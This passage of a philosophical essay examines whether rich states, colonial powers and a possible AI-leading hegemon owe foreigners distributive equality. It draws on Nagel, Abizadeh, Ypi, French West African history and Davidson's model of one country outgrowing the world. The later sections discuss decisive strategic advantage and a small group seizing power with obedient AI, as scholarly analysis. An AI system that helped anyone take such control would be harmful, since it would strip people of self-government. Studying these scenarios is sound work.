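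The WTO also regulates only trade, while a state regulates most of life. Walton thinks any minimum number of regulated areas would be arbitrary, and he asks whether a tyrant who gave up control of the schools would escape the charge of injustice. But some minimum seems necessary, because otherwise a traveler changing planes would acquire a claim to equality with the local citizens. Even with such a minimum, WTO members may owe the farmer a justification for the inequalities that trade rules produce, such as the effect of subsidies on her earnings, but not for the whole gap between her and a foreign citizen.

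### The world economy as a basic structure

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge made a broader argument long before Nagel's paper. Rawls held that justice applies to the institutions through which people cooperate, and Beitz and Pogge argued that the world economy is a set of such institutions. On Pogge's version, as Barry and Valentini explain in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, people cooperate in the relevant sense when they deal with one another under comprehensive and fairly stable rules that most of them know and follow. Two merchants who meet occasionally and swap goods are only interacting.

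The world economy has rules of this kind for capital, labor, trade and money. The powers of states also count as such rules, though less obviously. A government can tax, sign treaties that bind its citizens, decide who becomes a member and control the country's natural resources partly because other governments recognize its right to. When a general seizes power and sells his country's oil, foreign courts usually treat the buyer as the owner. This international rule helps to cause the poverty that follows, even if the poverty looks like a domestic failure. On this argument, Rawls's difference principle should apply to the whole system, and the farmer's 20 units would have to be justified in the same way as the income of the poorest citizen of a rich state.

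Defenders of Rawls reply that cooperation, as he used the word, includes fair terms and reciprocity, and that the world economy has too little of either. Abizadeh (2007) argues in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* that this reply confuses what must exist before a demand of justice can arise with what people need in order to satisfy it. Fair terms and shared institutions are things that justice requires people to create. If fair terms had to exist first, people forced to work for nothing would have no claim of justice, because nobody was cooperating with them fairly.

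Abizadeh also uses Rawls's reason for focusing on institutions. Many separate deals, each fair, can gradually concentrate wealth until later deals are no longer fair, and only institutions can prevent this. This is a problem for Nagel's picture of trade rules as bargains, because whether a bargain between a rich government and a poor one is fair depends on the background conditions, and the farmer is complaining about those conditions.

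Beitz later dropped the requirement of economic ties because he worried that it arbitrarily favored existing arrangements, and he moved toward a non-relational view. Abizadeh doesn't think this step is necessary. He thinks mere interaction is enough for justice to apply on the cooperative reading of Rawls, and global trade involves plenty of it.

Rawls also appealed to the basic structure's deep effects on people's life chances. Abizadeh points out that institutions can have such effects on people who take no part in them. One country's laws might let its factories poison the rivers of a neighbor with which it had no trade or diplomacy. If deep effects are what matter, then a powerful state's domestic laws could create duties toward foreigners without any global institution. But this is the least convincing argument for equality. The polluting country clearly owes its neighbor clean rivers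 and compensation. It isn't obvious that it also owes them an explanation of why its people are richer, unless the pollution is the reason.

### Coercion by a system of rules

Pogge also claims that rich countries coercively impose the global order on the poor. Valentini (2009), in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, describes the usual argument about this claim. Defenders of the political conception say that states joined the WTO voluntarily. Cosmopolitans answer that poor countries would have lost too much by staying out. The defenders reply that if staying out is so harmful, membership must be a great benefit, and the rich countries that offer it are more like a passer-by who helps a drowning child than like someone who pushed him in.

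Valentini thinks both sides have a point because they have different kinds of coercion in mind. On her definition, an agent coerces someone, with or without a threat, by foreseeably and avoidably restricting that person's freedom in a non-trivial way, compared with what it would have been if the agent had not acted. A system of rules coerces people if it restricts their freedom in the same way, compared with what it would have been without that system.

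She illustrates the difference with a chief executive who fires half his staff. By her definition he coerces them, but he may be justified if the company would otherwise have collapsed. The fired workers then have to take any job they can get, however unfair the terms. Nobody in particular has wronged them, but something may be wrong with a society whose rules leave people in that position. Everyone who supports such rules bears responsibility for them, and that responsibility depends on each person's position.

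The WTO does not coerce a poor country by inviting it to join, because the invitation adds an option. But the WTO is coercive as a system of rules. It has become so dominant that a country outside it can hardly trade, whereas without a dominant system there would still be trade, and some countries would have more freedom than they do now. Farm subsidies are coercive on both definitions. The rich governments that pay them can foresee that growers abroad will lose their livelihoods, and could stop paying them.

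Valentini counts a system as coercive if even a few people would be freer under some plausible alternative, which is true of almost any rules that matter. A critic might say that this makes coercion far too common, but Valentini can accept that, because for her "coercive" means only that the rules need a justification. Still, the broader the definition, the less we can infer from it about what the justification must be. She says that global rules constrain people in different ways from domestic ones and probably call for different principles. Her argument makes the WTO subject to principles of justice but leaves open how close to equality its members must come. Suttle's *Equality in Global Commerce* builds on coercion-based theories to work out standards for assessing WTO law.

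*A Brief for Pluralism* discusses Andrea Sangiovanni's use of the point about justification against coercion theories in general. In his example, someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a deadly storm should pay for the broken window but owes nothing extra for having entered, because entering was justified. Sangiovanni asks why a state whose coercion is likewise justified would owe anyone equality as compensation. The paper replies that compensation is the wrong model, because the storm justifies the break-in by itself, whereas coercive rule may become justified only when the rulers meet certain distributive duties. This reply is fair, but those duties could still fall well short of equality.

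### Borders

Abizadeh's best-known argument avoids the dispute over definitions, because border control is coercion in the ordinary sense. Suppose the farmer could earn 60 units a year picking fruit in the rich state. Its guards will turn her back, or, if she gets past them, its police will detain and deport her. She stays at 20, so the border leaves her 40 units worse off, compared with 10 for the poor child under the inheritance law considered earlier.

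Blake knows that borders are coercive, but he thinks that keeping out a would-be member requires a different justification from governing an existing one. Abizadeh asks what the relevant difference could be. Borders matter no less to people's lives than domestic law does, since migrants sell everything they own and risk death to cross them. The difference might be that law governs a state's coercion of its citizens, while officials treat foreigners largely as they see fit. But then a state would owe foreigners less because it coerced them lawlessly, which is perverse. Blake's most promising answer is that property and contract law set the terms of economic life, but borders do that too, because they determine who may work where.

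Blake could still insist that the rich state owes the farmer a reason for excluding her, not for its citizens' higher incomes. But the two are hard to separate, since exclusion costs her 40 units only because wages are so much higher across the border. If she could earn 25 at home and 30 abroad, she would have much less to complain about. A rich state could therefore answer her complaint by letting her in or by helping to narrow the gap, and it would need a good reason to do neither.

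Nagel replies that coercion alone does not entitle people to an egalitarian justification. A state forces foreigners to stay out, but it does not make its immigration law in their name or ask them to accept and uphold it. As quoted in Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), he writes, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required" that gives their interests equal consideration. The notes apply the same reasoning to trade, so a foreigner whom customs officers stop from selling to willing buyers has no more claim to an egalitarian justification than one whom guards stop at the border.

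Abizadeh thinks this is perverse in the same way as the appeal to lawless coercion, since a state could avoid duties of equality by denying any standing to the people it coerces. Nagel can partly reply that denying people standing doesn't free a state to treat them as it likes. A state that turns away a refugee whose life is in danger violates her basic rights, whatever it says about its laws. But this defense doesn't cover the farmer, who is in no danger, has enough to eat, and complains only about the 40 units.

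### Does anyone ask foreigners to respect borders?

Miklosi challenges Nagel's description of what happens at the border. Officials who enforce immigration law usually claim a right to exclude people, not just the power to do so, and philosophers who defend border control agree that they have this right. Every state claims it and, in principle, recognizes other states' claims to it. Miklosi therefore treats the world's borders as one scheme of coercion that many governments enforce. If the scheme is justified, people everywhere have a moral reason to respect borders, including borders that keep them out. That makes them participants in the scheme, and by Nagel's own reasoning they can ask for a justification of its effects.

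Nagel might compare the state to a homeowner who claims a right to keep strangers out, and thinks they have a duty to respect it, but doesn't owe them an equal share of her income. The comparison helps Miklosi, because the property law behind her claim has to be justifiable to people who own nothing. Miklosi argues that, similarly, no single state has to justify its immigration law to everyone on earth, but the system that gives each state its territory and its right to exclude has to be justifiable to everyone. If the overall distribution under that system is unjust, each state's right to control its borders is in doubt.

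A better reply for Nagel is that nobody runs the system. Parliament makes property law and can change it, but no institution decides how much territory each state gets or how rich its inhabitants will be. The community of states has no central decision-making or enforcement, so it is not a collective agent in the sense that Miklosi accepts. Each government speaks only for itself, so no one claims authority over the farmer on behalf of the whole system.

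This reply keeps Nagel's theory consistent, but it makes the farmer's claim to equality depend on whether governments have formed a joint body, which makes little difference to her. Guards stop her at every border she might want to cross, and their governments all tell her that she has a duty to turn back. It would be strange if she lost her claim for lack of such a body. Miklosi has probably shown that governments ask more of foreigners than Nagel admits, but he has not shown that anyone asks it in the foreigners' name.

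### How a hegemon would change existing duties

If Abizadeh or Pogge is right, the farmer already has a claim to equality, and an AI hegemon would not be the first to owe it to her. But a hegemon would change who can be expected to act. Suppose ten governments must agree to a new trade rule that would raise her income from 20 units to 24. Each has a duty to push for the rule, but each can truthfully say that it cannot make the change alone. If one of them became a hegemon able to impose the rule by itself, it could no longer say this. The other nine would keep some responsibility, because they could still support the change and help pay for it, but the hegemon's refusal would be enough to keep her income at 20.

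Whether the hegemon's duties would also be heavier depends on the theory. Abizadeh holds that everyone already has a claim to equality, so the farmer's claim would not grow. But the hegemon might be able to build fair global institutions that are not feasible today, and justice would then require it to try. Cohen and Sabel tie duties to making consequential rules, so a state that made more of them alone would owe more. Valentini argues that the right principles depend on how rules constrain people. If the hegemon's rules constrained foreigners about as much as a state's rules constrain its citizens, foreigners could make demands on it closer to those that citizens can make on their state.

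Nagel, by contrast, thinks no duties of global equality exist for a hegemon to inherit. But two of his replies depend on the present division of power. He can call trade rules a bargain because many governments negotiate them, but that would be hard to defend if one state wrote the terms and the others had no real choice but to sign. He can also say that nobody runs the system of borders, which would be false if one state's AI systems decided who may enter every country. Nagel would then have to rely entirely on his remaining condition and argue that the hegemon, however much it controlled, did not rule in the farmer's name.

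## Tyrannies and colonies

Whether that argument could succeed depends on what it means to rule in someone's name. The nearest precedents for a hegemon are tyrants and colonial powers, who governed people without asking them. Nagel's critics have used both to test his condition.

### The tyrant who stops explaining

Suppose a general conquers an island and takes a third of every harvest. Each islander keeps 20 units a year, and each of the general's officers lives on 100. For ten years he runs courts, calls the levy a tax and tells the islanders that they have a duty to pay it. Then he closes the courts and puts up a notice that his soldiers will shoot anyone who hides grain. The soldiers, the levy and the incomes stay the same.

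While the courts were open, Nagel's theory allowed an islander to ask why the officers had five times as much as she did. Once the notice went up, it apparently didn't, because nobody was asking her to accept anything. The American philosopher A. J. Julius objected in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) that if rulers owe equality only to people in whose name they rule, a tyrant who relies on force alone owes less than a democrat, and he can reduce what he owes by treating his subjects worse.

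Nagel can reply, as he can about borders, that basic rights still apply. On this view, the general's main wrong is threatening to shoot people, which has nothing to do with how goods are distributed. Similarly, a kidnapper owes his captive her freedom, and it would be odd for her to complain that he had more space in the house.

This reply works if the captivity lasts a week. If the kidnapper holds her for twenty years and lives off her work, he owes her more than her release. While he still holds her, she can also object to how he divides what she produces. The islanders are in her position, but under Nagel's theory they cannot claim that the division itself is unjust.

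### Julius's alternative

Julius shares Nagel's foundational assumptions, as Harry (2005) pointed out in *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post about a draft of the paper. But he replaces claimed authority with a different condition. Roughly, people owe others a justification when, for their own benefit, they deliberately steer what those others do.

The general gets the islanders to plant, harvest and hand over grain so that his officers can live well. On Julius's account, that entitles the islanders to demand terms they could accept, whatever the general calls the levy. Threats are only one way of steering people; employers use wages, and governments use property law.

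Steering also comes in degrees. A merchant who buys one shipload of the islanders' cloth influences them a little. A company that buys every crop and decides what they plant influences them much more, and the general directs most of their working lives. Chris Bertram, a philosopher who commented on the post, thought this improved on Nagel's theory, under which global justice would begin all at once when a world state was founded. On Bertram's reading of Julius, the demands of justice grow gradually as people in different countries cooperate more, so nobody has to choose between equality among compatriots only and a difference principle for the whole world.

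Another commenter, James Wimberley, described a case that is awkward for an all-or-nothing theory. European Union law gave him a right to live in Spain and bound Spain's courts and parliament, yet the Union is not a state. He suggested using the word "empire" for any coercive authority made up of partly sovereign states, and asked what kind of justice binds its citizens. Julius can say that these citizens owe one another more than strangers do but less than compatriots do.

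The trouble with Julius's view is that almost every transaction involves steering someone for one's own benefit. A baker who puts her best loaves in the window does this, and she doesn't owe her customers equal incomes. Julius needs to say how much influence calls for how much equality, and there is no obvious formula. Harry made a related point in the comments about whether a well-off person should give some of her own resources to less wealthy foreigners if governments do nothing to redistribute wealth between countries. As he understood Nagel's view, that question doesn't arise. It does arise on Julius's view, but Julius had not yet answered it.

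This vagueness matters less for the general, because he controls so much of what the islanders do that he would rank near the top of any plausible scale.

### Do rulers ever rely on bare force?

Nagel anticipated part of the objection. In a note to his article, he says that a colonial regime doesn't rule by force alone. It also expects its subjects to uphold its laws as participants, and it intends those laws to serve their interests. So he writes that "there is a sense" in which the regime imposes the laws in its subjects' name, even though they have no part in making them.

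This makes the condition much easier to meet. Officials need only demand colonial subjects' cooperation and say they are helping them, whereas Nagel's citizens were supposed joint authors of the law.

Defenders of Nagel have since answered Julius along the same lines. They argue that real coercive states tell people they have a duty to obey, and that the tyrants in Julius's examples, realistically imagined, would do so too. If so, Nagel's own criterion subjects those tyrants to demands of justice, and the perverse result does not occur.

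The same defenders keep Nagel's view that immigration control is different. He can consistently loosen his condition to include colonial subjects and still leave out would-be migrants, though loosening it might seem to make that harder. A colonial subject has to pay taxes, give evidence in court and perhaps serve in the army, and the governor tells her that the system is for her own good. A would-be migrant only has to stay away, and no one pretends that the border serves her.

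The defense depends heavily on its factual claim, which is plausible for most governments. Posting a soldier outside every house is expensive, and people who think they ought to pay a tax need less watching. The soldiers also have to be willing to obey. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinions.

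However, Hume's point does not give the defense enough support. It implies that a tyrant has to persuade his guards, but he could still tell everyone else only the penalty for disobedience. A ruler who policed people with machines would also have few guards to persuade.

The colonial record is mixed. The political theorist Lea Ypi distinguishes settler, commercial and civilizing colonialism in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*. France in West Africa and Portugal in Angola declared that they were there to educate the population, which is the kind of claim Nagel describes. The British East India Company began as an association of just over a hundred merchants, and for two centuries it worked alongside Indian authorities, acquiring trading posts and monopolies by agreement. For much of that time it could gain great power over people without claiming to be their rightful government.

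Military occupation is a harder case for Nagel's defenders. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupying army from forcing the inhabitants to swear allegiance to it. An occupier can therefore run a town for years, requisition its food and punish disobedience while openly denying that the townspeople belong to its political community. It may still say that they ought to obey, but it need not claim to act in their name, and it could truthfully say that most of its orders are for its own army's safety.

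Defenders could make their claim true by definition, by saying that a power that never claims obedience isn't a state, but Julius's objection would still apply. Under that definition, the general's regime would stop being a state when the notice went up, and the islanders would lose their complaint about shares at the same moment.

The objection would stand even if every ruler in history had claimed a right to obedience. Someone who thinks murder is wrong because it is illegal could point out that every country has a law against it. He would be right that every actual murder is wrong, but mistaken about the reason. Similarly, Julius can accept the facts about rulers and still ask why the islander's complaint about the grain should depend on the general's speeches.

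### From subject to member

If colonial rule does meet Nagel's condition, his premise supports duties of justice across borders. In *Associative Duties, Global Justice, and the Colonies*, Ypi, Goodin and Barry (2009) start from that premise, which is that members of a political association owe equality to one another and to nobody else. They argue that colonial powers and their colonies were also joined in political associations, and that living far from the capital does not make someone less a part of one. The colonized therefore had claims of distributive justice against the people of the colonizing country, and the paper argues that at least some of these claims outlast independence. Since the vast majority of countries have been on one side or the other of a colonial relation, an argument meant to limit equality would extend it across much of the world.

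Mráz classes this as a dispute about Nagel's facts, because it keeps his principle and applies it to more people. That seems right, and Nagel would find it hard to disagree about the period of colonial rule itself, given his own note about colonies.

These claims are separate from reparations. Suppose people in a colony live on 20 units a year and people in the ruling country on 100, and the ruling country takes copper worth 2 units a year from each inhabitant of the colony. Reparations would return the copper and do whatever else was needed to repair the harm. A distributive claim concerns the 80-unit gap and would exist even if the ruling country had taken no copper. Ypi and colleagues also regard colonial theft and violence as urgent matters of justice, but their argument does not depend on them.

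Being ruled by a state doesn't necessarily make someone a member of it. A prisoner of war in a labor camp is under a foreign state's complete control and has to work for it. His captors owe him decent treatment and, eventually, release. But few people would say they owe him an equal share of their country's wealth, because he isn't a member of their society in any sense.

Legal status is a poor basis for distinguishing a tyrant's subject from a colonial subject. Most colonial governments denied their subjects citizenship, and if that settled what they were owed, a ruler could escape a duty by refusing to recognize the people he ruled. The subjects' own acceptance of membership is no better a basis. Many colonized people rejected membership, and it would be strange if someone who resented foreign rule had a weaker complaint about its tax laws than a neighbor who welcomed it.

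A better test is what the ruler does to people over a lifetime. The camp interrupts the prisoner's life in his own society, whereas a colony's laws decide what a child born there can own, which jobs she can get and what taxes she will pay. Officials also expect her to help keep the system going. Most of what Nagel says about citizens is therefore true of her, whatever anyone calls her. This supports the step in places that a foreign power governed closely for generations, but much less in places where the colonizer held a few ports and left the interior alone.

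The argument has another gap. A voter in Lyon shared responsibility for the laws of colonial Senegal, but a laborer in Dakar shared none for the taxes that paid for schools in Lyon. The laborer could clearly ask for a justification of the laws that France imposed on Senegal, but it is less clear that he could ask for one of everything that made people in Lyon richer. A 1900 law kept French and colonial budgets separate by requiring the colonies to pay most of their own costs. Ypi and colleagues can answer that this separation was itself a decision made in Paris, and that it affected the laborer's income as much as any tax did. If a state taxed and spent separately in its rich and poor provinces, people in the poor provinces could certainly ask for a justification.

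### French West Africa, 1946 to 1956

French West Africa gives some idea of what happens when a colonial power accepts that its subjects are members. The American historian Frederick Cooper describes this history in *Decolonization and African Society* (1996) and *Citizenship between Empire and Nation* (2014). The federation stretched from Senegal to Niger. Until the end of the Second World War, most of its people were French subjects without the rights of citizens. The main exceptions were the inhabitants of four old coastal towns in Senegal. Officials could punish subjects without trial and make them work on roads and plantations.

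After the war, France needed a new justification for keeping its empire. In April 1946 the French parliament abolished forced labor in the colonies, and on May 7 it passed a law, named after the Senegalese deputy Lamine Guèye, that made everyone in the colonies a citizen. The new citizens could keep Islamic or customary law in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Many of them still could not vote, and Africans had far fewer seats in parliament than their share of the population would have given them. But officials now said that France and its overseas territories were one political community.

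African workers in Dakar held a general strike in January 1946 and won higher wages and, for some government employees, family allowances. The railways employed fewer than 500 Europeans, about 1,700 Africans on the permanent staff and more than 15,000 African "auxiliaries" with worse pay and benefits. The railway workers' union wanted a single staff structure for everyone. Nearly 20,000 railway workers went on strike in October 1947, and on most lines they stayed out until March 1948. The settlement gave them part of what they had asked for.

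Their argument was close to Nagel's. France told these men that they were citizens, expected them to obey its laws and had recently sent many Africans to fight in its army. They replied that France therefore had to explain why a European doing the same job earned more. Cooper emphasizes how hard it was for officials to resist this argument, because the workers were using the government's own description of the empire.

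A law of June 1950 promised civil servants equal pay and benefits whatever their origin. In December 1952, after a one-day general strike across the federation, parliament passed a labor code for the overseas territories that included paid holidays, union rights and a 40-hour week. Many people had been working 48 hours, and the unions insisted that nobody's weekly pay should fall. A laborer who had worked 48 hours at 10 francs an hour needed 12 francs an hour, a 20 percent raise, to earn the same in 40 hours. In 1953 workers in Guinea went on strike for more than two months to get that raise. By 1956 private employers also had to pay family allowances.

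In March 1956, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, until recently the minister for the overseas territories, told the National Assembly that Africans understood assimilation to mean an equal standard of living. To provide it, he said, the French would have to accept a fall of 25 to 30 percent in their own. Teitgen was arguing for a change of policy, and his figure was a rough estimate of the cost of full equality, which France had never come close to paying.

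The change came in a framework law of June 23, 1956, named after his successor, Gaston Defferre. It gave every adult in the territories a vote on a single electoral roll. It also gave the elected assemblies more power and created a council of mostly African ministers in each territory to run the local budget and most of the civil service. Paris kept defense, foreign policy and the currency. French salaries were no longer the relevant comparison for a teacher in Niger who wanted a raise. She now had to ask a government in Niger, which could pay her only by taxing people who were mostly much poorer than she was.

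Léopold Senghor, a deputy from Senegal and later its first president, objected that the law broke a federation into eight small territories, each too weak to bargain with France. He wanted West Africans to govern themselves together while staying in a larger union with the French. Guinea voted for immediate independence in September 1958, and France quickly withdrew its officials and aid. The other seven territories became independent in 1960.

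France had other reasons besides cost to pass the 1956 law. It had lost Indochina in 1954 and was fighting a war in Algeria, and African politicians had been demanding more power for years. The workers' victories also reached few people, because only a few percent of the population worked for wages. A 40-hour week didn't help a family growing millet. Someone like the farmer in the foreign-run country would have been among the last to benefit.

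Nagel's theory implies that while Paris claimed Africans as citizens, they could demand that it justify the gap between their incomes and French ones. It also implies that France could end that demand by ending the association, because nobody has a duty to stay in a common state. Ypi and colleagues would say that at least some of the demand survived the association.

Divorce is a helpful comparison for France's withdrawal from West Africa. A husband who earns most of the money can't end his obligations by moving out on the day his wife asks for her share, especially if she gave up other opportunities during the marriage. West Africans had spent decades paying taxes and building railways under rules made in Paris, and it would be unfair if France could avoid their claims by leaving just as those claims became expensive. But divorce settlements usually divide what the couple built up and help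 the poorer spouse through the change, without keeping the two households equal forever. This suggests that France had a large but temporary duty to the new states, and that they had no permanent claim to French living standards. What France did in Guinea would still have violated that duty.

### Should alien rule become fairer, or end?

Many people would object that colonized people were entitled to demand independence, and that a colonial power could not satisfy that demand by offering higher wages.

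Ypi's version of this view doesn't appeal to national identity or to a people's ownership of its land. She thinks arguments from land rights have a poor record. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defended European settlement in North America by arguing that hunting peoples occupied more land than they needed. Basing territorial rights on good government doesn't help much either, because colonizers said they governed better than the people they displaced.

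In Ypi's view, colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. This can happen in how the association begins or in how it works afterward. She compares colonial rule to a forced marriage, which is still forced even if the husband shares his income equally with his wife.

She therefore requires people's consent, given in good faith. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, by which Britain claimed New Zealand, shows why good faith matters. In the English text, Maori chiefs gave the Crown all the powers of sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave it only "the government over their land" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship.

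But Ypi also thinks that groups that come into contact have a duty to set up fair institutions together. A group may act wrongly by refusing a fair offer, though the other group still has no right to force it to accept. She thinks a wrongly imposed association can become acceptable over time if its principles come to follow the will of the people it wronged. A fuller version of the 1946 citizenship law, with equal votes and the agreement of West Africans, might have met that standard. The actual law did not give them an equal say, and higher wages could not make up for that.

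Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, replies that Ypi's view condemns too much. She imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, then governs it reasonably justly and gives everyone equal rights, including a vote. On Ypi's view this is wrong because Canadians never consented. But most Spaniards never consented to the government of Spain either, and a policeman doesn't need an attacker's consent to stop him. If the test is an equal capacity to change the law, every democracy fails it, since the American president can change the law far more easily than an ordinary voter.

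Ypi could say that the wrong is done to Canada as a group, whatever happens to individual Canadians. Valentini rejects this because she thinks groups matter morally only through the people in them. She concludes that colonialism was wrong for countless reasons, such as murder, exploitation and racism, but that the takeover procedure itself was probably not a further wrong. If she is right, a foreign ruler who respected everyone's rights and shared wealth fairly might give people no grounds for complaint.

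In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) finds that conclusion as hard to accept as the idea that slavery is fine under a kind master. He thinks Ypi can answer the point about Spain by appealing to people's will rather than their consent. Most French citizens never agreed to be French but support their institutions, whereas most Algerians under French rule rejected theirs. He still thinks her account is too broad, because it also covers Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, which he does not regard as colonialism.

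His own explanation is that colonial rule damages a community's ability to decide its future. Suppose a couple disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do it the husband's way. Although the husband got what he wanted, the outsider has wronged him too, because he had an interest in making the decision with his wife. Members of a political community have the same kind of interest, provided they are committed to deciding things together and their community is reasonably just.

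Whether Crimea counts as a colony matters little to the question of what rulers owe, since people in both places could have a claim to govern themselves. Renzo's example of the couple is more useful because it explains what a fair share leaves out. It appeals to an interest that belongs to individuals, so Valentini's objection to treating groups as basic doesn't apply. If Sweden ran Canada well, each Canadian would still have lost the chance to run it with the others. But Sweden has given the Canadians in this example equal votes, so they have lost a say as a separate people, and some would mind that much more than others.

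Self-government does not require a separate state. In 1946 many West African leaders wanted to decide their future together with the French, on equal terms.

People can have a claim to both self-government and a fair share. A ruler who ought to leave still has to treat people fairly until he goes, just as the kidnapper in the earlier example owes his captive both her freedom and compensation for twenty years of work. Problems arise when a ruler offers one in place of the other. France extended citizenship in 1946 partly to hold its empire together, and in 1956 it devolved power partly to limit what citizenship would cost. If Ypi and colleagues are right, West Africans could accept self-government in 1956 without giving up every claim they had gained as citizens.

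## A country that outgrows all the others without ruling them

Unlike tyrants and colonial powers, who governed the people whose work they lived on, a country that led in AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined without governing anyone abroad. The farmer's country would keep its own laws, clinics and police, and she would notice the leading country's power mainly in the prices she paid and received.

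In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. A country might also win such a lead in a war. Forethought, which published the piece, is a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI.

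### Why a lead would widen

In recent history, most economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If one country's economy is eight times as large as another's and both grow at 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks AI could change this. A country that doubles its output today does not double its workforce. But if AI systems and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its extra output on more of them, and they would produce still more output to spend. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He represents this with the equation

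Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

For example, let the leader start with an output of 100 and the follower with 50, and let k be 0.0002.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output divided by follower's |
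| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 50 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 200 | 4% | 67 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 500 | 10% | 83 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 20% | 91 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49 | 5,000 | 100% | 98 | 2% | 51 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can't hold for that long. Davidson expects growth to slow eventually as technology approaches its limits.

The follower reaches 100 in year 50, and from then on it would repeat the leader's path 50 years late. The delay stays the same, but it produces a larger relative gap between the two economies as growth speeds up. Davidson imagines a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At 3 percent growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

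Nobody in the follower has to become poorer for this to happen. If the farmer lives there and incomes keep pace with national output, her income rises from 20 units a year to about 39 over the 49 years, while a typical citizen of the leader goes from 100 to 5,000.

### What the leader would have to do

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but real countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form one economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

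He illustrates how the United States might get there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If AI likewise multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would rise from 25 percent to about 70 percent. The same multiplication would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds. The comparison shows how big the change would have to be, but it is weak evidence that the change will happen, since Britain took four centuries and ended far below half of world output.

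The leader would also have to be willing to give up trade. No country makes everything it needs, and chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the possibility of withdrawing to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

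Davidson is least sure about the remaining condition, that the leader must stop its technology from spreading. Followers can copy what a leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China grow so fast in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by, for instance, telling German workers how to turn a car plant into a robot plant, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own country richer and exclude other democracies from trade. Davidson doubts that it would do so in ordinary circumstances. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies, who together produce about half of world output, to try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. He also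 considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI systems to control the economy.

Even a huge lead might not last, because other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the rest. Its share would then no longer depend on having better technology.

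### How far this is from the present

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers examines whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. The first was the period when industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world economically.

The studies it collects predict that AI will raise GDP by between about 1 and 45 percent, in most cases over about ten years. Even the highest figure is far too low for Davidson's scenario. If American output rose by 45 percent and no other country's output rose, the American share of the world economy would go from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

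But the council mostly sets aside AI that could do everything people can. For that kind of AI, it cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than two years, about as fast as Davidson thinks one country would need to grow to leave the others behind. So the two papers have such different numbers largely because they are about different kinds of AI. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect even the more powerful kind to speed up growth much.

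The Council of Economic Advisers also reports that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, based on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total. The US lead in model quality was much smaller. According to a Microsoft report that the council quotes, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the seventh, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. This suggests that knowledge spreads much faster than computing capacity.

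American policy also partly conflicts with Davidson's conditions. The council describes the administration's aim as "global dominance through technology exports", and a country that sells its AI everywhere gives everyone a chance to learn from it. That strategy seems more likely to lead to American systems running things abroad than to an American economy that outgrows all the others.

### Nothing new for Nagel or Blake

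Suppose a country pulls ahead only by growing. Its officials cannot tax or arrest the farmer, and they do not tell her she has a duty to obey. Its purchases affect what she pays for land and fertilizer, but it makes no rules about either. On Nagel's theory, she and the leading country's citizens still belong to separate political societies, so she has no more right to ask them to justify 5,000 units than she had to ask them to justify 100. Blake would agree, because the leading country does not enforce its property laws against her.

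A decisive strategic advantage would not change this. It would let the leader coerce the farmer, but Nagel and Blake are concerned with the force and authority a power actually exercises. A man doesn't have to justify his income to his neighbor just because he is strong enough to rob him. An enormous economy also wouldn't necessarily give the leader such an advantage. The American economy is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can make it do.

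But the leader's growth could create more humanitarian duties. As Tan notes in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* (2006), opponents of global equality can still object to a gap between countries if it deprives poor people of basic goods through the market. For example, factories make nitrogen fertilizer from natural gas. If the leader bought most of the world's gas to power its data centers, fertilizer might become so expensive that the farmer's income fell to 8 units. The humanitarian duty would require the leader to give her only 2 units, even though its purchases had cost her far more. That is hard to accept, and most people would probably say the leader also owed her some compensation. Compensation would make up her loss without closing the gap.

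### Withheld technology

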